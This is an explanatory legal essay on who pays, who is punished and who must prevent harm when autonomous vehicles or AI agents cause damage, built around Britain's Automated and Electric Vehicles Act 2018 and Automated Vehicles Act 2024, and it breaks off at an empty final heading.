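# Allocating legal responsibility for harms caused by autonomous AI agents: the British law on self-driving vehicles as a model

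## Why is it hard to say who is responsible when a machine acts on its own?

When a machine harms someone while no person is controlling it, the law must decide who compensates the victim, who (if anyone) is punished, and who must prevent it from happening again. Great Britain has legislated on these questions for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act), the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act), a company is responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is mostly free of blame for it. Britain has no equivalent statute for AI agents, the software systems that now make payments, run code and operate equipment with little supervision. The vehicle scheme is an obvious candidate for a model, and judging whether it is a good one requires first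 understanding the problem Parliament was trying to solve.

### Two accidents

Suppose a car is driving itself while its owner reads in the front seat. The car turns left across a cyclist's path, hits her and breaks her leg.

Suppose a company that hosts booking systems for small hotels has an AI agent delete duplicate accounts. The agent mistakes one hotel's account for a duplicate and deletes its reservations and the backup. The hotel double-books some rooms, leaves others empty and loses much of its summer business.

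Civil law governs who pays. To get money, the cyclist and the hotel must each find a defendant and a legal ground for the claim. Criminal law governs punishment. A prosecutor must prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences require a state of mind or a standard of conduct that a machine cannot have. Preventing a repeat falls mainly to regulators, who demand information, set conditions and withdraw permission, sometimes before anyone has been harmed.

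With an ordinary car, all three inquiries lead to the driver. The cyclist's claim is based on her carelessness, the police prosecute her for it, and the court that convicts her can take away her licence. Without a driver, the inquiries no longer have a common answer. Fewer of them apply in the hotel's case. Deleting the wrong file by accident is not normally a crime, and the agent has no licence to take away. The data protection regulator would get involved because of the guests' names and addresses, but it would be concerned with the guests' data, not the hotel's lost summer business.

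### The rules courts already have

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Every driver owes this duty to other people on the road, and English courts hold even a learner to the standard of a competent driver.

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If a tiger mauls someone, its keeper is liable however secure the cage was. Product liability, which in Britain falls mainly under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is strict in a narrower way. A producer must pay for injury, or for damage to private property, caused by a defective product, but the victim must still prove the defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people generally have a right to expect.

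An employer can also be liable without any fault of its own, under the rule of vicarious liability, for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If a clerk at the hosting company had carelessly deleted the hotel's records, the company would have been liable for the clerk's carelessness. But software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so the company cannot be vicariously liable for what its software does. The hotel has to show that a human was careless, or rely on its contract.

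Other rules divide the loss among those responsible. If the cyclist was riding at night without lights, the court reduces her damages for contributory negligence by whatever share it thinks fair. If two companies are liable for the same injury, she can generally recover the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can then claim contribution from the other. It is a large advantage to her that she can stay out of the dispute between the companies, but she must first prove a case against at least one of them.

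Liability is worth little against a defendant with no money. Parliament therefore requires anyone who uses a motor vehicle on the road to be insured against injuring other people, and the insurer must generally pay a judgment against the driver even where it could have refused to pay its own customer. But ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured person is liable. If nobody was legally at fault, the insurer owes an injured cyclist nothing, and that outcome is much easier to imagine when a car drives itself. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 closes this gap by making the insurer itself liable.

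Unlike the cyclist, the hotel has mostly suffered pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Negligence law generally doesn't compensate this kind of loss. The usual example is *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a 1972 Court of Appeal case in which contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The steelworks recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not for the further melts it could have sold had the power stayed on. There are exceptions, chiefly where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's affairs, and a contract can entitle the claimant to compensation that negligence law does not. It is also debatable whether deleted records count as damaged property. These problems rarely arise in road traffic law because cars mostly cause injury and property damage.

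### What autonomy does to them

Liability in negligence depends on how someone behaved, but in the first accident nobody's behaviour at the moment of the crash is worth judging. The owner was reading, as the car's design allowed. Any carelessness happened earlier, in the choice of a sensor, inadequate testing or a software update, and the cyclist's lawyer must find it in years of engineering work.

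Learned systems are also hard to predict. Engineers train them on examples instead of writing a rule for each situation, so they can behave in ways that the engineers did not intend and cannot fully explain afterwards. This matters less in law than people tend to assume, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Any company that lets an agent delete files can foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong ones. Breach is harder to prove. The claimant has to say what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and she may be unable to do so if no one can reconstruct why the system acted as it did.

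Responsibility is also hard to assign because several parties may have contributed to the harm. One firm may have built the car, another the driving software and a third the maps, while a fleet operator handled maintenance and the owner put off an update. Each has an incentive to blame the others. The firms an injured person would sue also hold the records that would settle the matter. A court can order them to hand over the logs, but the claimant first needs a plausible case, and then an expert who can read them.

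The British government relied on a version of this argument when it brought the second statute to Parliament. In a paper on the Bill, available from the UK Parliament, it found "fundamental uncertainty" in existing law over who is responsible for the safe operation of self-driving vehicles. It described this uncertainty as a barrier to deployment and valued the industry at £42 billion. The statute was therefore meant partly to give companies enough legal certainty to invest, so it may suit victims less well than a scheme designed only for them.

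### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as making payments, running code or moving a machine, without a person approving each step. The 2024 Act's definition of self-driving is similar but stricter. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. An AI system is therefore still an agent when its user is watching and ready to stop it, but a car under the same supervision does not count as driving itself under the Act.

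Up to five parties are involved with any AI agent. A model developer trains the underlying AI model, and an agent builder turns it into a working agent by giving it instructions, memory and permissions. Both are developers in the broad sense. A deployer puts the agent to work for itself or its customers, and a user gives the agent a task. A tool provider supplies the service the agent acts through, such as a database or a payment system.

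In the hotel's case, every one of these parties could have prevented the loss. The model confused two similar names. The agent builder allowed deletion without a confirmation step. The hosting company, as deployer, set the agent to work on live records, and its employee, the user, typed a vague instruction. The database provider allowed access to both the original and the backup with a single password. None of these failures looks outrageous on its own, which makes it hard to choose a defendant. One party can also fill several roles. A large technology company may fill four, and a hobbyist who downloads a free model and connects it to his own bank account fills nearly as many.

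### How much of the British scheme is in force

The liability part of the 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021. It applies only to an "automated vehicle", which section 1 defines as a vehicle on a list kept by the Secretary of State for Transport. The law treats an unlisted car as an ordinary car, even if it can drive itself. In early May 2026 the official page, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), still listed no vehicles, so the insurer's new liability had not applied to any vehicle in its first five years.

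The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend legal reforms, jointly reviewed the whole of the law on self-driving vehicles. The review took four years and ended with a report in January 2022, according to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. Parliament based the Automated Vehicles Act on the commissions' recommendations, and it became law on 20 May 2024.

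Only the general provisions in Part 7 of the Automated Vehicles Act took effect on the day it became law. Ministers bring the rest into force in stages, by regulations. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records the first provisions brought into force in 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) covers the passenger permits and the marketing rules.

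| Part of the 2024 Act | In force | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Part 7 | 20 May 2024 | General matters, such as the making of regulations |
| Sections 55 and 56 | 1 January 2026 | Existing offences on tampering and vehicle parts now reach self-driving equipment and software |
| Part 5, with small exceptions | 15 May 2026 | Permits for automated passenger services |
| Marketing regulations under section 78 | 7 January 2027 | Words such as "driverless" become reserved for listed or authorised vehicles |
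| Part 1 | Expected in the second half of 2027 | The self-driving test, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use regulation |
| The user's immunity from driving offences | Expected in the second half of 2027 | Protection for the person in the driving seat |

Most of what makes the 2024 Act interesting as a model is not yet operating. No vehicle has been authorised, and none can be at present, because the power to authorise is in Part 1, which is not in force. Even once it is, section 2 bars the Secretary of State from using that power until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle drives safely enough. The transport minister put a draft out for consultation on 17 June 2026 and told MPs that he plans to lay the statement before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement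 of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of that year.

The timetable is tight. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, covered authorisation, operator licensing, insurance, sanctions and the investigation of incidents. It closed in March 2026, and Simmons & Simmons noted that the government had still not responded by late July.

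### The 2026 pilots

Ministers did not want to wait until 2027 for driverless taxis and buses, so they opened a pilot scheme, which has taken applications since 22 May 2026. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out the rules. Successful applicants may run vehicles on public roads without a safety driver, the person who sits ready to take over. A service does not qualify if it needs someone to control the vehicle, or to watch it and be ready to step in immediately. Remote staff may only advise the driving system.

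Each pilot needs a special order exempting the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The vehicle must also be on the 2018 Act's list, and a pilot that carries passengers needs a permit under Part 5 of the 2024 Act. The applicant must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must also report safety-relevant occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them and provide a fuller report within 30 days. The pilot's insurance must cover the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act. That liability will therefore apply for the first time to vehicles in a pilot, well before any vehicle is authorised under the 2024 Act.

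The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants the passenger permits, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The Law Commissions' reason for a national scheme was that the old licensing categories do not fit a vehicle without a driver, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026). A rental car that can drive itself to the customer's destination, for example, is hard to distinguish from a taxi. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reports that TfL has promised guidance on when it will consent but has given no date for it.

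Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in what they call an autonomous taxi service. It had 12 cars, according to Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026), and every car has a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explained that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the ordinary category for minicabs, and that no operator in London had finished even the first stage of the permit process. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had planned to start a commercial London service in September but still had no permit in the middle of the month, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026). On 1 November the Uber and Wayve cars still carried licensed drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More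 Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

Under a private hire licence, the driver is legally responsible for the whole journey, even when software is steering. If the car turned across a cyclist's path and hit her, she would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, and her lawyer would first ask what the driver was doing with his hands.

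## Who pays the injured person when a car drives itself?

The cyclist's claim would be much simpler if the car were an automated vehicle under the 2018 Act and had been driving itself. She would claim against the car's insurer, without having to prove that a driver or engineer had been careless. The insurer would owe her the money in its own right and could then decide whether to pursue anyone else.

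Part 1 of the 2018 Act sets out when the insurer owes this money and how it can recover it from others.

### When the insurer must pay

Section 2 sets three conditions: an automated vehicle caused an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, the vehicle was insured at the time, and someone suffered damage as a result. A vehicle is "driving itself" when it is in a mode where no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

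Compulsory motor insurance normally does not cover the driver's own injuries, but under section 2 an insured person who was reading while her car was driving itself can claim for injuries in a crash like any other victim. A single policy must cover both the human's driving and the car's. *Automated vehicles*, the Law Commissions' joint report, explains that separate policies would invite disputes about which of the two was in control.

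The Crown and some public bodies, such as local authorities and police forces, do not have to buy motor insurance. If one of their uninsured vehicles causes a crash while driving itself, the owner is liable instead of an insurer.

The Act covers death, personal injury and most property damage. It excludes damage to the automated vehicle itself, to goods it was carrying for payment, and to property in the insured person's custody or control. The owner therefore needs other cover for her car and for the laptop on the back seat. The Act also excludes pure economic loss, so a café that loses a day's trade because a crash closes the street gets nothing under section 2. A victim can still claim wages lost because of an injury, since courts treat them as part of the injury claim.

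The insurer's liability for death or injury is unlimited. For property damage, its liability for any one accident is capped at the figure that applies to compulsory motor insurance generally, which ministers raised to £1.2 million at the end of 2016. A warehouse fire could cost more than that, but the warehouse's owner could still sue the manufacturer for the rest, because section 2 does not change anyone else's liability.

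### Victims and users who were partly to blame

A victim who helped to cause the accident, or her own injuries, receives less compensation. Section 3 applies the ordinary rule of contributory negligence, but must do so indirectly because the insurer was not driving and did nothing careless. The court imagines that the victim is suing somebody else and treats the car's behaviour as that person's fault.

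A harsher rule applies to the person in charge of the vehicle. She gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate, for example in fog that the system could not handle. If poor performance by the software also contributed to the accident, she keeps her claim, but the court reduces it. Her mistake does not affect what other victims receive.

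Insurers can add their own exclusions to the policy only for software. Section 4 lets a policy exclude or limit what an insured person receives for her own injuries if the accident resulted directly from a software alteration that the policy prohibited and that she made or knew about, or from her failure to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the car is unsafe to use without it. A spouse insured on the same policy can lose cover because of an alteration only if he knew that the policy prohibited it. The insurer must still pay a stranger whom the car hits, but can then reclaim the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows.

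It is unclear how owners will know which updates are safety-critical. The insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft, in its response *Call for Evidence*, told the government that the new rules must settle this, along with who installs the updates and how quickly. It doubted that the annual roadworthiness test would catch many missed updates, because new cars are exempt for three years and an update released a week after a test could go uninstalled for another 51 weeks.

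### From a list to authorisation

The list that determines which vehicles the insurer's liability covers is due to disappear. Schedule 2 to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deletes section 1 of the 2018 Act and applies the liability to any vehicle that the Secretary of State has authorised under the 2024 Act. Authorisation will then both allow a car to drive itself and make its insurer liable if it crashes while doing so.

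The meaning of "driving itself" will change too. A car will count as driving itself if it travels while an authorised feature is engaged, and the authorisation will specify when a feature counts as engaged. This is better for victims because it is much easier to check a log for whether a feature was engaged than to decide in court whether anyone needed to be monitoring the car.

Another amendment may be less welcome. At present, the insurer is liable only if the vehicle is insured, but in future an "insured person" must be using it, meaning someone whose use of the car is covered by a policy. If the policy covers only the owner, and her brother borrows the car without asking, the present wording arguably makes the insurer liable because there is a policy on the car, but the new wording seems not to.

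Schedule 2 is not yet in force, and the official text of section 2, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, still has the 2018 wording.

### A worked example

The facts and figures here are invented. A car is driving itself along a dual carriageway while its user reads. It moves into the left-hand lane and hits a motorcyclist who is coming up on that side well above the speed limit. The car then strikes the barrier, injuring its user. A court values the motorcyclist's injury at £900,000 and his motorcycle and kit at £8,000, and finds him a quarter to blame because he was speeding. It values the user's injury at £40,000.

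| Loss | Full value | Reduction | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist's injury | £900,000 | £225,000 | £675,000 |
| Motorcycle and kit | £8,000 | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| User's injury | £40,000 | None | £40,000 |
| Total | £948,000 | £227,000 | £721,000 |

The motorcyclist and the user both receive compensation without having to explain why the car changed lanes. The motorcyclist receives £681,000, and the user receives her full £40,000 because she did nothing wrong.

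The insurer may now want its £721,000 back. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or a binding agreement has fixed what it owes, section 5 puts anyone else who was liable to the victims under the same liability to the insurer. In England and Wales, the insurer then has two years to sue.

The insurer's obvious claim is against the manufacturer. Section 5 creates no new liability for manufacturers, so the insurer has to prove whatever the motorcyclist and the user would have had to prove if they had sued the manufacturer themselves. It has two main ways of doing so.

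Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the insurer must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injuries. It might show that a side sensor failed to register the motorcycle, or that the software misjudged the motorcycle's speed. The manufacturer will probably answer that no human or automated driver could have been expected to allow for a motorcycle going that fast. The manufacturer also has a complete defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it supplied the car.

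To succeed in negligence, the insurer must prove that a reasonably careful manufacturer would have found and fixed the fault, which means examining how the company designed and tested the system. The insurer may have to prove negligence even for some of the small items, because the 1987 Act covers only property that the victim used mainly for private purposes. If the motorcyclist was a courier on his working bike, the Act would not cover the £6,000 for the motorcycle and kit.

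If the insurer proves a defect and the bike was private, it can recover the full £721,000. If it fails on both grounds, it bears the loss and will try to recoup it through premiums. It could still pursue the motorcyclist (in practice, his insurer) over the user's £40,000, because his speeding contributed to her injury.

Section 5 also stops an insurer from profiting by settling cheaply. Suppose the motorcyclist had needed money quickly and accepted £600,000. If the insurer then recovered £681,000 from the manufacturer for his injuries and property, it would have to pay him the £81,000 difference.

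### Did the car cause the accident?

The victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove that the car caused the accident. The motorcyclist will find this easy, because the car hit him. Causation is harder to prove when the car hit nobody. In the Law Commissions' example, an automated vehicle stops unexpectedly, the car behind it stops as well, and a third car runs into the second. It is uncertain whether the automated vehicle caused that collision. Section 8 helps the victim a little, because the vehicle only has to be a partial cause.

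The people the commissions consulted disagreed about whether "caused" implies some element of fault. If a car "causes" an accident only when it drives worse than it should have, victims will still have to prove bad driving, and they will need the manufacturer's records to do it. Most insurers wanted guidance so they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave the question to the courts.

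The commissions also left the matter to the courts. They judged the Act "good enough for now" and proposed a review once there was practical experience. Of the 58 respondents who answered the question, 38 agreed and five disagreed. Stewarts Law, a firm that acts for claimants, warned that without clarification many victims would face long and expensive litigation. The commissions' caution is defensible because nobody can foresee every kind of crash, but the first few victims of indirect collisions will bear the cost of the litigation that clarifies the law.

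### Why recovery is harder than paying

An insurer trying to recover its money can face most of the problems that the 2018 Act removes for victims. The 1987 Act comes from a European directive of 1985, and it is uncertain how far it covers software delivered over the air. The commissions also heard that opaque algorithms can make it hard to prove that there was a defect or that it caused the crash. Claims under the 1987 Act expire ten years after the producer last supplied the product, and a car may last longer than that.

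The commissions expected insurers and manufacturers to settle many of these disputes out of court. They thought product liability would play only a limited role, because victims would already have been compensated and regulators would set the safety standards. A fine from the safety regulator would not bind a civil court, but the commissions expected the court to give it great weight.

Hughes (2026), in *Intact’s Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*, reports that Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact thinks motor insurers are not yet ready for the liability and recovery problems that self-driving vehicles bring. The Law Commission, in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), said the 1987 Act was no longer fit for purpose and named insurers among those who had raised concerns.

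The consultation that followed, the Law Commission's *Product liability*, opened in October 2026. It proposes that the definition of a product should include software, and that courts should presume a defect in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty unless the producer proves otherwise. The presumption could make a large difference to an insurer whose claim depends on a neural network that nobody can explain. The consultation also proposes compensation for damage to property used both privately and professionally, which might include a courier's motorcycle. But the commission does not expect to publish its final recommendations until late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them, so the first recovery claims will probably proceed under the existing law.

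### Who has the data?

Insurers now settle most claims by asking drivers what happened. A driver who was reading may not know, and the car may have been empty. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers told the commissions that claims would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to defend without data from the vehicle. An insurer may not even be able to tell whether the car was at the scene, since existing systems can miss a low-speed collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

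Whether the user in the example receives £40,000 depends on whether the log shows that the self-driving system was active. According to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, available from the UK Parliament, she can claim for her injuries if the system was active and the car caused the crash. If the system was inactive and she caused the crash, she cannot claim for them unless she has bought separate injury cover. She will also pay the policy excess and lose any no-claims discount.

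In Recommendation 73, the Law Commissions said the authorities should require vehicles to record the date, time and place whenever a self-driving feature is switched on or off, the car detects a collision, or it issues a transition demand, which is a timed demand that the user take control. They also recommended that the company holding these records keep them for 39 months. Victims usually have three years to sue and often wait until the end of that period, so the commissions added three months for the insurer to ask for the data and the company to find it. If the insurer asked within the 39 months, the company would have to keep the data until the insurer had received it.

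Storing the records would be a small burden, because the commissions estimated that each vehicle would produce only about 5,000 entries a year, in a plain text file. Half of the people they consulted agreed with their original proposal to keep the records for three years, while the rest were split between those who thought this too long and those who thought it too short. Children's claims are harder to cover. In England and Wales, a child hurt at the age of five can sue until she is 21, but the records could be gone before she is nine. The commissions accepted this because they aimed to cover the great majority of claims rather than all of them.

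In Recommendation 74, the commissions proposed that whoever controls the data should have a legal duty to disclose it to insurers who need it to decide claims fairly and accurately. This duty would give companies a clear basis for sharing the data under data protection law. It would also address the competition concern that a manufacturer could push customers towards its chosen insurer by refusing data to the others (described in the commissions' summary, available from the Scottish Law Commission).

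The 2024 Act does not impose that duty, but it allows ministers to make data-sharing a condition of authorising vehicles and licensing operators. In its call for evidence, the government accepted recommendation 74 but said only that it would "consider" making disclosure compulsory. It was also considering the 39-month period, because the international guidelines it is relying on set no minimum. Without a duty, insurers would have to get data through agreements with manufacturers and customers.

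The government does have a fairly detailed idea of what cars should record. The planned timestamps would probably show:

- when the car starts and stops driving itself;
- when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while it is doing so;
- when it starts and ends an emergency manoeuvre;
- when it detects a collision.

The draft international rules would attach a location to each entry. The government's list leaves out transition demands, which the commissions wanted recorded. After a collision or another safety-critical event, the car would also have to store fuller data, probably including what its sensors picked up, how it moved, and what acceleration, braking and steering the system had requested.

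The timestamps should be enough for the motorcyclist and the user to get paid, but not for the insurer to win its case against the manufacturer. To prove a defect, the insurer needs at least the sensor data, and probably the software version and test results, all of which the manufacturer holds.

Manufacturers told the Law Commissions that insurers might look beyond the data they needed to pay victims, searching for evidence to use in product liability claims. Insurers wanted firm duties to share data promptly, with penalties for failure. In more recent discussions with government, manufacturers have generally supported sharing data to settle who is liable, as long as the amount is proportionate. Insurers have asked for more, including data to price policies and to investigate crashes between other vehicles that a self-driving car may have caused.

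DAC Beachcroft supports the Association of British Insurers in calling for compulsory data sharing in a standard format, but accepts that requests going beyond liability need strict limits to protect privacy. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation*, says it is unresolved whether insurers should receive only basic status data or fuller operational records.

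The narrow version would still compensate victims, which is the main purpose of the 2018 Act. But insurers would recover less from manufacturers, and motorists would pay for some defects through their premiums. Manufacturers would also have less financial reason to fix those defects.

### Cars that nobody has insured

Section 2 makes the insurer liable only if the vehicle is insured. Driving without insurance is an offence, but some people do it, and others will have a policy that leaves out self-driving cover.

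Victims of uninsured drivers can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which the insurance industry funds as the insurer of last resort. Under its agreements with the government, the victim must have a claim against an uninsured or untraced driver. When a car was driving itself, the victim may have no such claim, because no driver did anything wrong. Without a policy, there is no claim under section 2 either. The motorcyclist in the example would have to sue the manufacturer himself, or prove that someone such as the owner had been careless.

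The confusion could grow as ownership becomes more varied. The government's call for evidence makes the registered keeper responsible for insuring a car that has a person ready to take over. For fleets of vehicles that need no such person, the government expects the licensed operator to buy the policy, but a private individual who owns such a vehicle may still have to insure it.

The Law Commissions recommended that victims of uninsured self-driving vehicles receive compensation equivalent to that for victims of uninsured conventional vehicles, and everyone who responded on the point agreed. The Commissions wanted the government to arrange this before authorising the first self-driving vehicle. In December 2025 the government was still working on a solution with the Motor Insurers' Bureau.

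## Who answers for the way the car drives?

Compensating the motorcyclist doesn't stop the same model of car from making the same mistake the next day. To prevent that, the 2024 Act makes a company answerable to the regulator for how the car drives. This applies only to cars that don't need a driver's attention, so the Act begins with a test of whether a car qualifies.

### The self-driving test

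To satisfy the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle must have a feature that whoever designed or adapted the vehicle intended to let it travel autonomously. The vehicle must also be able to do so safely and legally using that feature.

A "feature" is a set of operations that the vehicle's equipment performs, such as sensing the road, planning a path and steering. The equipment includes software and any outside electronics that interact with the car, so a feature can rely partly on a remote server.

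A car does not count as travelling autonomously if somebody must watch it, so the intended use matters as much as the quality of the software. A driver-assistance system that never made a mistake would still not qualify if its maker expected the driver to keep watching.

"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, which is roughly anything that would be an offence if a person were driving. The Secretary of State decides how much risk is acceptable and, when assessing safety, must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles.

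The result can vary with place and conditions, so the same car may pass on a motorway in daylight and fail on a country lane at night.

### Authorising a feature

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) distinguish authorisation from type approval, the established process for checking that a model meets technical standards. A car needs type approval before anyone can register it. Authorisation determines whether legal responsibility for the driving moves away from the person in the driving seat.

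An authorisation can cover a single vehicle or every vehicle of a type, and the vehicle must pass the self-driving test for at least some travel on roads. For each feature, the authorisation must specify:

- whether the car needs a user-in-charge, meaning a person who is in a position to control it but is not doing so;
- how the feature switches on and off;
- the places and conditions in which the car passes the test.

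If a car has one feature for motorways and another for car parks, the authorisation must make it possible to tell which of them, if either, was engaged at any moment.

Ministers can make general rules for all authorised vehicles and attach further conditions to a particular authorisation, so a shuttle that circles an airport need not meet the same conditions as a car sold to the public. An authorisation takes effect when it goes on a public register, which also names the company responsible for the vehicle.

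### The authorised self-driving entity

That company is the authorised self-driving entity. Section 6 requires ministers to make rules designed to ensure that every authorised vehicle has one at all times. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, including after a change in traffic law that could make the way it drives illegal.

The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do what the rules require of it. The Act sets no minimum sum and lists no qualifications, leaving both to regulations. The entity need not be the car's manufacturer, so a company that writes driving software and installs it in other firms' cars could take the role.

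When one company is named, the regulator does not have to search among the makers of the car, the software and the maps, as the cyclist's lawyer had to. If an outdated map sends a car the wrong way down a one-way street, the regulator can go straight to the entity. The entity may then have a claim against the map supplier under their contract, but the regulator does not have to wait for the outcome.

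The arrangement depends on the company's survival. If the company collapses and nobody takes its place, the car no longer meets a requirement of its authorisation, and the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw that authorisation. The owner of a car with ordinary controls could still drive it herself, but a shuttle without a steering wheel would have to stay in the depot.

### The traffic infraction

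Under section 44, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while an authorised feature is engaged, it does something that would be an offence if an individual were in control. Doing something that would make a person liable to a penalty charge, such as driving in a bus lane, also counts.

The regulator is therefore judging an imaginary driver. This is easy for offences such as speeding, which depend only on what the vehicle did. Careless driving is harder to judge but still workable, because the law compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver. For offences that depend on what the driver knew or intended, section 44 requires the regulator to assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

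The assumption can help or hurt the company. Someone who deliberately drives at a pedestrian may be guilty of attempted murder, but a car cannot commit the equivalent infraction, because nobody can prove what an imaginary driver intended. It could still commit the infraction of dangerous driving. But a driver who fails to stop after a collision has a defence if she proves that she did not notice it. Nobody can prove that about an imaginary driver, so a car that fails to register a bump and carries on seems to commit an infraction.

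In the motorcyclist's case, the regulator would ask whether a competent and careful driver would have seen him and stayed in lane. If so, the car committed an infraction. If even that driver would have missed a motorcycle coming up so fast, the car committed no infraction, and the entity faces no sanction for the manoeuvre. The insurer pays him £681,000 either way.

The definition also covers driving outside the places and conditions in the authorisation. If a car keeps driving itself in fog that its authorisation excludes, the entity still answers for any infraction the car commits.

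### Journeys with nobody ready to drive

Driverless taxis and delivery vans will travel with nobody inside who could take over. They will need a licensed no-user-in-charge operator as well as an authorised self-driving entity. Section 12 gives the operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The operator must meet the same broad requirements of good repute, financial standing and competence as the authorised entity. The Department for Transport compares the role in some respects to a bus operator's, and expects it to include maintaining and insuring the vehicles and knowing where they are.

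The operator's staff deal with problems that don't need an instant response, such as a fallen tree across the road, a flat tyre or a passenger who has been sick. They are not remote drivers. If they had to watch each car and be ready to brake, the car would not be travelling autonomously.

One company can hold both roles, as a firm that builds its own driving system and runs its own taxis probably would. Or a software company could be the entity for cars that a ride-hailing company operates. The division then matters because, under the Act, the Secretary of State can penalise the operator only for breaching its licensing rules, but can penalise the entity for a traffic infraction itself, unless the operator's breach was the only cause.

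The examples below are invented, and assume that the licensing rules require tyre checks and a prompt response to breakdowns.

| What the driverless taxi does | Who can face a sanction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a temporary traffic light and drives through on red | Entity | The car committed an infraction and the operator broke no rule |
| Breaks down in a quiet side street, where nobody at the control centre notices it for an hour | Operator | It failed to detect a problem and respond |
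| Skids through a red light solely because the operator skipped a tyre check | Operator | Its breach was the whole cause of the infraction |
| Skids through a red light because of the same bad tyres and because it drove too fast for the wet road | Both | The operator's breach was only part of the cause |

Two separate companies would have good reason to argue before the regulator over the last two rows.

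### What the company does not take on

The 2024 Act neither makes the company liable to crash victims nor transfers the driver's criminal guilt to it, though people often read it in one of these ways. The mistake is easy to make because the Department for Transport's own notes describe companies that will "assume liability for the way that an automated vehicle drives". The same paragraph explains that the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act, together with a power to order redress, covers civil claims by other road users.

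The motorcyclist can still sue the company, but he would have to prove negligence or a defect, as he would without the 2024 Act. Being the authorised self-driving entity does not in itself make the company liable to him.

The power to order redress is the closest the Act comes to a civil remedy. If road users suffer because of an infraction, the Secretary of State can order the entity to compensate them, and they can then recover the money as a debt. The order can cover even inconvenience or annoyance, so drivers stuck for an hour behind a stalled car might be compensated. But the Secretary of State decides whether to make an order, and victims have no right to one.

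A traffic infraction is also not a crime. If a car drives through a red light and kills someone, the entity is not guilty of causing death by dangerous driving but faces regulatory sanctions, ranging from an order to fix the fault to a financial penalty or the loss of its authorisation. It can be prosecuted for giving the regulator false safety information. It can also be prosecuted for corporate manslaughter, but a conviction requires a gross failure in how its senior managers ran its activities. A bereaved family may well feel that regulatory sanctions are a poor substitute for a criminal trial.

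### Cars with neither a driver nor an operator

The Act makes it a serious crime to put a car on the road with nobody responsible for it. Under section 53, it is an offence to use a road vehicle in a public place with no individual in control or in a position to take control. This does not apply if a licensed operator oversees the journey and an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged whenever nobody is in a position to drive.

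The offence also covers anyone who causes or permits such use, so a fleet company could commit it by sending out cars without a licence. An individual could also commit it by climbing into the back seat while her car is driving itself on the motorway, if the car's authorisation requires a user-in-charge. The accused has a defence if she proves that she did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, the true position.

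The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the vehicle causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death. The wording of the more serious offences does not require the vehicle to have driven badly. Courts may still require some fault in the driving, because the Supreme Court did so in *R v Hughes* (2013), which interpreted a similar offence of causing death while driving uninsured.

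Ministers have not yet brought section 53 into force. Nobody can hold an operator's licence yet, so the driverless pilots would otherwise be illegal.

### How well must the car drive?

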